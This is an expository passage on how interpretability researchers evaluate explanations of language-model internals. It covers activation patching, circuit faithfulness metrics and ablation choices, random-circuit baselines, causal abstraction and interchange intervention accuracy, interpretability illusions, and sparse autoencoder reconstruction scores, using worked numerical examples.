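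Suppose d is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A patch that raises d to 1.5 has a recovery of 4.5/6, or 75%. A patch that raises it only to 0 has a recovery of 50%, even though the model then favours neither name. Recovery also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. If Anna gives the drink in the corrupted prompt, neither "Mary" nor "John" occurs twice and d might be 0, so a patch that raises d to 1.5 would have a recovery of 50% instead of 75%.

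Copying the whole activation at "to" after the last layer always gives 100%, because that activation already determines the answer. Copying the input embedding (the vector that represents a word before the first layer) at every position where the prompts differ (here, only one) also gives 100%, because it turns the corrupted run into the clean one. Both patches would score 100% even on a network with random weights, provided d differed between the two prompts, so neither can show how a model solves the task.

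Patching a whole activation a few layers earlier can have the same weakness. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed, the last group of heads copies the remaining name to the output. Once those heads have added "Mary" to the activation at "to", copying that activation recovers the answer whether or not any earlier heads steer attention away from "John". High recovery there shows that the name has been determined by that layer, but not how. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small completes only 79.7% of such prompts correctly, so perfect recovery on the rest reproduces a wrong answer.

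### Donors that share the answer but not the reasoning

The clean prompt is a poor donor for finding out what a patch carries, because it shares both the answer and the reasoning with the behaviour under study. Other donors separate the answer from the reasoning. In the table, the recipient is always the corrupted prompt, in which Mary gives the drink, and the patch replaces the activation at "to" in a middle layer. That activation might already hold the answer, or only an intermediate result, "not John", which later layers use to choose between the names in the sentence.

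| Donor prompt | Output if the activation holds the answer | Output if it holds "not John" |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary |
| The name of Jesus's mother was | Mary | Mary or John |
| When Anna and John went to the park, John threw a ball to | Anna | Mary |

The usual donor gives the same result whether the patch carries the answer or the intermediate step. The second donor has the same answer, but the model gets it from memory. If that donor works as well as the first, the patch is carrying the answer. The third donor shares the repeated name but not the answer, so an output of "Mary" would be good evidence that the patch carries the intermediate step. An activation can also hold both, which would give mixed results. Researchers can narrow the patch to a learned subspace of the activation, though learning the subspace adds another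 way to get a high score.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so the right answer after "A B C D … A B C" was "D". They swapped the activation at the last position between prompts with different answers. At the first three layers, the swap never made the model give the answer from the prompt the activation came from. At the most effective layer, it did so 92% to 98% of the time.

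They also swapped activations between prompts made of rare words and prompts made of common ones. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the donor prompt at least 94% of the time, which they take as evidence that the model handles both kinds of prompt in the same way. But if the activation already holds the word to be copied, the swap would work even if the model had used different steps for each kind of prompt. Their tests on the circuits themselves are better evidence that the mechanism is the same.

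### What a circuit has to satisfy

A circuit is a stronger claim than a successful patch because it specifies which parts of the network produce the answer. Wang and colleagues judged their circuit, 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, by three criteria, all based on F, the average gap between the scores of the right and the wrong name. Faithfulness compares F for the circuit C and the full model M, and completeness compares it again after the same parts are removed from both. Minimality requires that, for every part v of the circuit, there is some set K of other circuit parts for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large, where C∖K is the circuit without the parts in K.

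The minimality test first removes a set K of other components because a circuit can contain backups. If two sub-circuits are identical, removing one affects the result only once the other is gone, so both belong in the circuit.

The direction of patching affects whether a search finds such backups. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* distinguishes OR junctions, where either of two inputs is enough, from AND junctions, where both are necessary. Corrupting one input at a time has no effect at an OR junction, so a search can miss both inputs. Restoring one input at a time in a corrupted run has no effect at an AND junction. Most discovery methods corrupt a clean run, so they tend to leave out backups. A search for the smallest faithful circuit also tends to leave them out, because one input from each OR junction is enough for faithfulness. The paper recommends patching in both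 directions and comparing the results.

A circuit C that includes the whole network M is perfectly faithful and complete, because the two give the same results whatever is removed from both. Only the minimality criterion excludes it. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researchers also report the circuit's size.

F has another weakness, which is that it ignores every word except the two names. Suppose the model could output only three words, and a circuit changed the score of just one of them:

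| | Score for "Mary" | Score for "John" | Score for "the" | Gap between the names | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 94% |
| Circuit | 5 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 2% |

The circuit is perfectly faithful by this measure, but it would nearly always say "the". Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next words, detects the difference. It is 0 for identical outputs and about 3.8 here. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, turns it into a score with both a baseline and a ceiling:

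f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

Here KL_cut is the divergence after cutting every connection, so the full model scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

To test a circuit, researchers have to replace everything outside it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders list seven published studies that each did this differently. They also re-tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. The original test replaced whole attention heads with their averages, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them, and recovered 87% of the model's gap between the names.

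Replacing single connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With averages and the circuit's own token positions, the median was well over 100%, although this version best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues describe. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, and so did ignoring token positions. The score was also higher when the names ran "John and Mary … John" than when they ran "Mary and John … John".

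The score also depends on whether the gaps are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the model's gap between the names is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1. Averaging the gaps first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gives substantially higher scores. Some single prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average partly because scores far above 100% offset scores far below it.

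Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, ran into the same instability when they looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single exam question. On one marketing question, the model favoured the right option by −0.04, which means it slightly favoured the wrong ones. On a corrupted version the figure was −0.16, and for a circuit it was 0.10. The usual formula gives a recovery of about 215%, mostly because the gap it divides by is only 0.12. They propose this score instead:

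1 − min(|clean − circuit| / |clean − corrupted|, 1)

It penalises overshooting as much as falling short, and it always falls between 0 and 1. The circuit in the example scores 0 because it differs from the model more than the corrupted prompt does.

Ablation methods can disagree about which connections belong to a circuit. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network that a compiler had built to run a known program, which computes the share of letters so far that are "x". One connection carries only each letter's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems irrelevant, but replacing it with zeros destroys the position information and makes the connection seem essential. Three discovery methods had fallen short in an earlier study that scored them against the circuit implied by zeros, but all three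 were perfect when scored against the circuit implied by activations from other inputs.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the correct circuit depends on the choice of ablation as well as the set of prompts. For the sentence about Mary and John, replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it. If those activations were replaced with zeros, the circuit would have to compute that information itself.

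A looser rule about what to keep can raise scores even more. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections that a discovery method had selected under all five of their conditions, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model. Many studies instead keep all of a component's outgoing connections if at least one was selected. Under that rule, accuracy rose to between 0.51 and 0.99. In the largest model it rose by 0.85, so most of that model's apparent accuracy came from connections that the method had not selected.

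### Random circuits as a baseline

A faithfulness score needs a comparison with random circuits, just as attribution scores need one with random highlights. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made this comparison for published circuits. They studied six, two of them from compiled networks whose correct circuits are known. The other four came from trained models:

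- the circuit for the sentences with two names;
- Greater-Than, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year;
- Docstring, which predicts the next variable name in a description of Python code;
- Induction, which continues a repeated sequence.

Random circuits were built by adding random paths from the input to the output until they reached a given size. The two-name and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model's connections. The Docstring and Induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the connections.

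Beating a random circuit that contains 90% of the model is less remarkable than it sounds, because a random circuit can fail if it misses even one essential connection. If each connection had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all of 10 essential connections 35% of the time, and all of 100 only 0.003% of the time. The result is good evidence that the published circuits contain connections that work together, but it doesn't show that everything in them is necessary or that nothing is missing.

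Shi and colleagues therefore added three stricter tests. The first checks whether the circuit and the model outperform each other about equally often. The second checks whether the model's performance is statistically independent of the performance of what remains after the circuit is removed. The third compares the effect of removing each connection in the circuit with the effect of removing a connection from a random path added to the circuit.

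| Circuit | Performs like the model | Removal leaves no trace of the task | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled networks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Two names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

About 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's connections and 20% of the two-name circuit's could be removed without a loss of faithfulness. Some of these connections may be backups, which Wang and colleagues' definition of a circuit would keep.

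Removing a circuit was a less reliable test than isolating it. For the two-name and Greater-Than circuits, replacing the entire model's activations with those from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. Mixing activations from two runs can apparently move the output further from the original than running the whole model on the corrupted prompt. The effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead.

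Other random baselines are easier to beat. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits, and each outscored all 100 random sets of the same number of connections. But the random connections did not have to form paths, and the circuits in the largest model keep only 2.8% of its connections, so a random set of that size could easily leave most routes from input to output broken. Khadka trained a program to prune connections and tested it on seven behaviours that were not used in training. Random circuits of the same size scored 0.00 on all seven, no better than an empty circuit. Beating a baseline at the bottom of the scale shows that the choice of connections matters, but almost any sensible method would beat it.

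Wu and Barez report that random circuits score about 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and ARC. Their measure compares only the answer options, and their corrupted prompts replace the question but keep the options, so a circuit that ignores the question can still come close to the model's answer. Scores also cannot fall below zero, so bad results cannot offset lucky ones. On MMLU's astronomy questions, a standard method for finding circuits needed about 100,000 connections, 25.9% of the model's total, before it beat random selection.

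Wu and Barez's own method does much better. It builds one circuit from the question and one from each of nine paraphrases, then keeps the most faithful of the ten. With 1.3% of the connections, the selected circuits have an average faithfulness of about 0.6 on MMLU. Choosing the best of ten by the same score the paper reports would raise any method's result, so the fair comparison is with the best of ten random circuits. Wu and Barez ran this comparison on the astronomy questions, and the random circuits stayed near 0.2 until they had more than 50,000 connections. A score of 0.6 is halfway between that baseline and a perfect score.

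### Different circuits with the same score

More than one circuit may beat every random circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted a circuit three times for each condition, each time with new prompts for the same task. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits. Yet each circuit did about as well on the other extractions' test prompts as on its own. A single extraction therefore cannot show which connections the model needs and which are interchangeable.

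The same problem could lead researchers to see specialised mechanisms where there are none. Circuits extracted from prompts with rare words differed from those extracted from prompts with common words by more than chance would explain. To test whether these differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all conditions and added those found in only one. The added connections helped on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. Random connections gave almost no benefit, so the added ones were useful, but not for any particular kind of word. The researchers also trained small networks to follow two different rules, and their tests correctly detected two mechanisms in those networks, so the negative result is unlikely to come from an insensitive test.

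### When the better circuit gets the lower score

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this picks the wrong circuit. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit has an obvious advantage. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts and its behaviour on 100 others. Behaviour usually meant how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, including when the model was wrong. For Greater-Than, it meant how often the circuit gave a later year. A pair was misranked if the circuit with the better behaviour had the lower faithfulness.

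The baseline for these results is a score unrelated to behaviour, which would misrank about half of all pairs, or slightly fewer because of ties.

Geng and colleagues made variants of published circuits by swapping some of their parts for others, then compared circuits in pairs. With resampling, which replaces activations outside the circuit with those from another prompt, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of the Greater-Than pairs. Replacing the activations with zeros instead raised this to 53.4%, no better than chance. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness was on average 25.5 percentage points worse in behaviour.

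They then compared circuits that four automatic discovery methods had found on four tasks in trained language models.

| Discovery method | Misranked with resampling (%) | With averages (%) | With zeros (%) | Average loss with resampling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 1.82 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 1.10 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 1.96 |

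The error rates of 13.2% to 24.4% in the resampling column look worse than they are, because most of these mistakes are between circuits that behave almost identically. With 100 test prompts, a loss of one point amounts to one prompt. But among the edited circuits, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling led to a loss of at least five points. Changing the formula doesn't solve the problem either. In 8% of the comparisons between discovered circuits, KL divergence and two measures based on the gap between right and wrong answers all ranked the worse circuit higher.

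Geng and colleagues also used resampling to measure the behavioural yardstick, which favours resampling over zeros and averages when they judge each method against it. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% shows that the choice between zeros and resampling strongly affects which Greater-Than circuits are rated good, but it doesn't by itself establish that resampling is right. They also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism.

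They argue that the misrankings occur because the replacements change signals that a circuit's parts still receive from outside it. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the worse circuit lost at least half a point. They restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. In 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. Restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough in 60 pairs.

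The experiment supports Geng and colleagues' explanation, though with 50 attempts, close pairs have many chances to switch order. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often restoring signals reverses a correct ranking. Restored signals may also supply information that the circuit could not have computed, so the researchers offer the procedure as a diagnosis rather than a better faithfulness score.

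## Matching algorithms to networks that cannot perform them

Researchers often want to go beyond finding a circuit and say which algorithm it carries out, such as "find the repeated name, then output the other one". The main framework for testing such claims is causal abstraction. It counts an algorithm as a description of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network. The test works as follows:

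1. Propose an algorithm and name its intermediate variables.
2. Choose or learn a map that links each variable to part of the network's activations.
3. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copy the part linked to one variable from the source run into the base run.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm, and compute its answer.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

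IIA = (1/N) Σᵢ [network's answer after swap i = algorithm's answer after swap i]

The bracket is 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of swaps.

### One swap by hand

A common test case is hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm has two variables, one for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does, and answers "yes" if the variables are equal.

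Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, wrote a small network by hand that carries out this algorithm. In a simplified version, the inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1, and there are four hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The network outputs "yes" if h₁ + h₂ = h₃ + h₄. The map links the first variable to h₁ and h₂, which are both 0 when the first pair matches. The last row of the table shows the base run after those two units are swapped.

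| Run | Input | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 1, 0 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | Same | Different | No |
| Source | 1 0, 1 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Different | Same | No |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | | 1, 0, 0, 1 | Different | Different | Yes |

The algorithm predicts "yes" and the network answers "yes", so the swap counts as a success. Both original answers were "no", so a patch that only carried over the source's answer would have failed.

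Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own units. The usual method, distributed alignment search, therefore learns an invertible map φ that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. It reserves some coordinates for each variable, swaps those, and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. Gradient descent adjusts φ to make the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's, so training optimises almost exactly what IIA measures. Most researchers restrict φ to rotations. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work in which a rotation was enough to find the hierarchical equality algorithm in a trained network, although attempts to match it directly to sets of units had failed.

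### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all possible texts are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
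- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see in the small equality task, which has 16 possible inputs. Suppose a network has memorised all 16 answers and never compares any two numbers. If the inputs are numbered from 1 to 16, φ can map input k to the coordinates (k, k). The first coordinate stands for the variable "the first pair matches", and the second is spare. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so the first is always enough to work out the variable's value.

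Swapping the first coordinate from input 5 into a run on input 12 gives (5, 12). No ordinary input has these coordinates, so the designer of φ can choose which activation they stand for. The designer works out the algorithm's answer for the first pair of input 5 and the second pair of input 12, then picks an unused activation that the rest of the network turns into that answer. Doing this for all 240 mixed combinations gives an IIA of 100%, but the designer made all the comparisons while constructing φ. With infinitely many inputs, the countability assumption guarantees that enough unused activations remain.

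The swaps do change the network's answers, an effect that a probe's accuracy alone cannot show. But a powerful enough map, like a powerful enough probe, can do the task itself.

### High scores on random networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but doesn't show that it can be learned from data. Its last assumption also excludes networks that fail the task. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested learned maps experimentally, including on networks with random weights. They compared leaving the units unchanged, applying a rotation, and applying a non-linear map built from a reversible neural network.

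The first experiments used hierarchical equality, with a list of four numbers in place of each object, and a three-layer network with 16 units per layer. On the trained network, IIA with a rotation fell substantially in the third layer, which a researcher might take as a sign of where the network stores the two comparisons. With a non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggested a location. On a network with random weights, the best of five attempts with the most complex map reached over 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

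Another algorithm for the same task copies the first list unchanged into a variable and does all the comparing in a single later step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every map, even on the trained network, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. The non-linear map could exceed 99% on a training set of 1,000 swaps but did not get above 55% on its usual training set of 1.28 million, apparently because it lacked the capacity to memorise so many cases. Maps that people can train are less powerful than the one in the proof, so they can fail in practice.

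The second set of experiments used sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm records in a single variable whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other person. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The two smallest models cannot do the task even after full training, but the algorithm could still be matched to them, with somewhat lower scores than before training.

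As the model trains, simpler maps become enough for a high score. The largest model begins to do the task at around step 3,000, but a non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly throughout training, even on the initial random weights. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Rotations came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed its accuracy on the task. The eight-layer map's score is therefore almost useless for judging what the model has learned, but the complexity of the simplest map that works seems to be informative.

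These scores are all on sentences that the map did not see in training, so an ordinary held-out test does not expose the problem. Sutter and colleagues exposed it with a stricter test, in which the training and test sentences no longer had names in common. Even a complex map then found no match in the random model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the rotation fairly high. The maps for random models had probably learned something about particular names.

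### Limiting the map

The simplest reply is that the theorem concerns unrestricted maps, and Sutter and colleagues agree that the same triviality does not arise for linear maps. One of their experiments shows how much restricting the maps matters. It uses two algorithms that combine three comparisons, P, Q and R. The first computes "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and the second computes "Q and (P or R)", so they always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, then tested each network for both algorithms.

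With rotations, the right algorithm scored about 100%, and the wrong one scored about 75% on the first network and 65% on the second. The difference almost disappeared with non-linear maps. These results are good evidence that rotations can distinguish between algorithms, though the experiment favoured rotations because the training had placed each variable in a fixed set of units.

If networks store some variables non-linearly, a method restricted to linear maps can miss them. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's order of magnitude. They knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues call the choice between linear and unrestricted maps a dilemma, since a linear map may miss real structure and an unrestricted one finds structure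 everywhere. They see no principled way to settle it, and compare it to the unresolved dispute over how powerful a probe should be.

Researchers can still report scores for maps of several sizes, on both the trained network and a random copy. For the largest Pythia model, these scores would show that the rotation is informative but the eight-layer map is not.

### Whether every match is an explanation

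Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem long before language models existed. They argued that if any mapping from an object's physical states to a program's states is enough for the object to run the program, then almost any object runs almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the same causal relations as the program's parts. Geiger and colleagues treat the theorem as a stronger form of Putnam and Searle's argument because it satisfies even Chalmers's causal requirement.

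They are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because a researcher with the right map can control the network's answers in the way the algorithm predicts. But they argue that not every such claim explains much.

One of their examples is a circuit for hierarchical equality in which one part records whether the first pair matches and another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part checks the second pair separately. But if the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match too, so relabelling the parts makes the circuit fit the two-comparison algorithm exactly. However, changing the "first pair" variable then requires rewiring the part that computes the answer.

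Many people would say that this circuit does not really use the two-comparison algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation, which they think should predict behaviour in new situations. Suppose we explain how a child does the task with shapes and faces by saying that the child compares each pair and then compares the results. If the child can also tell up from down, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. A map tailored to the cases already observed gives no reason to expect this.

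The experiment with new names is a small test of generalisation, and it separated the trained model from the random one even with non-linear maps. This makes generalisation a more promising standard than linearity alone, although researchers have to decide which input changes an explanation should hold under.

### Directions that activate a dormant pathway

Even a linear map can produce effects that don't occur when the network runs normally. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that copy only one direction of an activation.

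Take an activation with two coordinates. The first is 1 for one kind of sentence and −1 for the other, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, although later layers would respond if it changed. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate disconnected and the second dormant. Neither passes on any information about the sentence. Now patch from a sentence with activation (1, 0) into one with (−1, 0):

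| What is copied | Result | Effect on later layers |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | None |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | None |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | None |
| The diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | The second coordinate is now 1 |

The two activations differ by √2 along the diagonal. Copying that difference adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the base activation, which changes both the dormant and the disconnected coordinates. A search for the direction with the largest effect will therefore find the diagonal.

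Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, again on two-name sentences. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for whether the recipient's name comes first or second, once in the eighth MLP layer and once in the residual stream just after it. Wang and colleagues had attributed no significant role in the task to this MLP layer, a feed-forward part of the network. The table shows how much of the gap between the two names' scores each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

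| What they copied | MLP layer (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Disconnected part alone | 0 | 13.9 |
| Whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

In the MLP layer, most of the learned direction's effect depends on a disconnected part, meaning one that has no influence on later layers, and copying the whole activation slightly helps the model give the right answer. Such directions are easy to find because the layer compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions with no influence on its output. In the residual stream, the disconnected part is defined as the part with no influence on the three main name-copying heads, and most of the effect remains without it. Makelov and colleagues present the residual-stream direction as a success for the method.

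Testing on held-out sentences with new names, objects, places and templates did not reveal the problem here either. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu's group argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating patches rather than a fundamental flaw, and that whether something is an illusion depends on the definition of causality.

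The definition matters in the two-coordinate example because the same activation can also be measured along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). It then has two active signals whose effects on later layers cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this alternative description but find it implausible for real models, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a cancelling pair.

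### When a part does more than the whole

Whichever description is right, a large effect from a learned direction is weak evidence by itself. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares learned directions with patches of the whole activation, which involve no learning. It proves that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In GPT-2, the learned direction had an effect of 46.7% and the whole MLP activation had an effect of about −8%, so on this approximation the rest of the activation contributed about −55%.

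Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. For film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained with this objective moved the answer 3.0 times as far as copying the whole activation did, measured just before the output. Across six small models, the figure ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. Earlier in the network, the usual objective also produced effects at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

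An excess does not prove that a direction is spurious. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also exceeded the whole activation (140.7% compared with 123.6%), and it passed the other checks. IIA can miss an excess entirely because it measures only whether the answer changed. A patch that moves the scores three times too far counts the same as one that moves them just far enough.

### Several algorithms for one network

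A good match may also be only one of many. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues (2025) showing that several different algorithms can fit the same network, and that a single algorithm can fit different parts of it. A high IIA therefore supports one algorithm over another only if the researcher has tested both. Comparing the IIA with guessing is not enough, because in the experiment with P, Q and R, the wrong algorithm reached 65% to 75% even when the map was a rotation.

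## Sparse autoencoders compared with partly random ones

Researchers have to propose an algorithm before they can test whether a network follows it. When they have no proposal, they often train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations, hoping that its dictionary will show which concepts the network uses. Nobody has a list of the right concepts to check the dictionary against, so the autoencoder's scores need baselines too.

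### What reconstruction measures

An autoencoder's encoder turns an activation h into a list of coefficients z, and its decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximate activation ĥ:

z = f(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Training sets the matrices E and D and the constants b and c. The function f sets many coefficients to zero, for example by replacing every negative number with zero. Each column of D is one dictionary vector, and researchers call a coefficient together with its vector a latent. A common training objective is to minimise

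loss = average of (‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁)

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared error, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' sizes, and λ sets how heavily training penalises them. Other designs limit the number of active latents directly. With h̄ for the mean activation, the usual score is

explained variance = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

and researchers also apply it to reconstructions that pass through a written description.

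An autoencoder that always predicts the mean activation gets a reconstruction score of 0. One that copies its input can score 1, using two latents for each number in the activation, one for positive values and one for negative values. Copying requires about as many active latents as the activation has numbers, which is 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. A typical autoencoder for that model uses 160 active latents. A high score therefore means little unless the number of active latents is also given.

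Limiting the number of active entries does not rule out a lookup table that stores the average activation for each token and ignores the rest of the text, because the table needs only one active entry at a time. Suppose each activation is a single number, which is 4 and 6 on two occurrences of "bank" and −1 and 1 on two occurrences of "the". The table predicts 5 for "bank" and 0 for "the". Its squared errors add up to 4, compared with 29 for always predicting the mean of 2.5, so it explains 86% of the variance without using context. An autoencoder that explained 90% would remove only about a quarter of the table's error.

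On real models, the table's score depends on how much of the variation comes from the current token. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) give indirect evidence in *Tokenized SAEs* that this share is large. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents in a public autoencoder for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They added a lookup table to the decoder so the latents no longer had to represent the current token. The new autoencoders reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active latents, and fewer than 5% of their latents responded to any single token.

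Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 latents from each autoencoder by hand, without knowing which autoencoder each came from. On a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), adding the table raised the average score from 1.7 to 3.0 for one common design. The sample is small, but the finding agrees with the other results.

### Loss recovered

Another way to judge a reconstruction is to put it back into the language model and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Researchers usually compare this damage with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros:

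loss recovered = (L_zeros − L_autoencoder) / (L_zeros − L_original)

Here L is the model's prediction loss, and lower is better. Zeros can disrupt later layers so badly that L_zeros is extremely high, which makes almost any replacement look good. In this invented example, the last three columns apply the formula with three different reference points:

| Replacement | Loss | Recovered, against zeros | Against the mean | Against the lookup table |
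|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 12.0 | 0% | Below 0 | Below 0 |
| Mean activation | 7.0 | 56% | 0% | Below 0 |
| Lookup table | 4.5 | 83% | 63% | 0% |
| Autoencoder | 3.5 | 94% | 88% | 67% |
| Original activation | 3.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When zeros are the reference, a constant that contains no information about the text recovers more than half of the loss. The autoencoder recovers 94%, but it closes only two thirds of the gap in loss between the lookup table and the original model. Dooms and Wilhelm avoid using zeros as the reference by dividing the increase in loss by the original loss, which gives 0.5/3.0, or 17%, for this autoencoder.

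An autoencoder can also score highly by doing something close to copying its input. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders on Apertus-8B, a language model. Two of them recovered 99.8% of the loss with about 160 active latents. The third recovered 99.999%, but about 4,080 of its 65,536 latents (6.2%) were active at a time. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, so this autoencoder used nearly as many coefficients as a copy would need.

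### Good reconstruction from the wrong dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether good reconstruction means an autoencoder has found the right concepts. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known concepts, each a random direction in 100-dimensional space. Every activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions with varying strengths. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active latents. To measure recovery, they took each concept's highest cosine similarity with any dictionary vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A random dictionary would have almost no chance of reaching 0.8 for even one concept.

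When all concepts were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. One of them, BatchTopK, exceeded 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 concepts. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for every activation, while BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more latents than others. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit.

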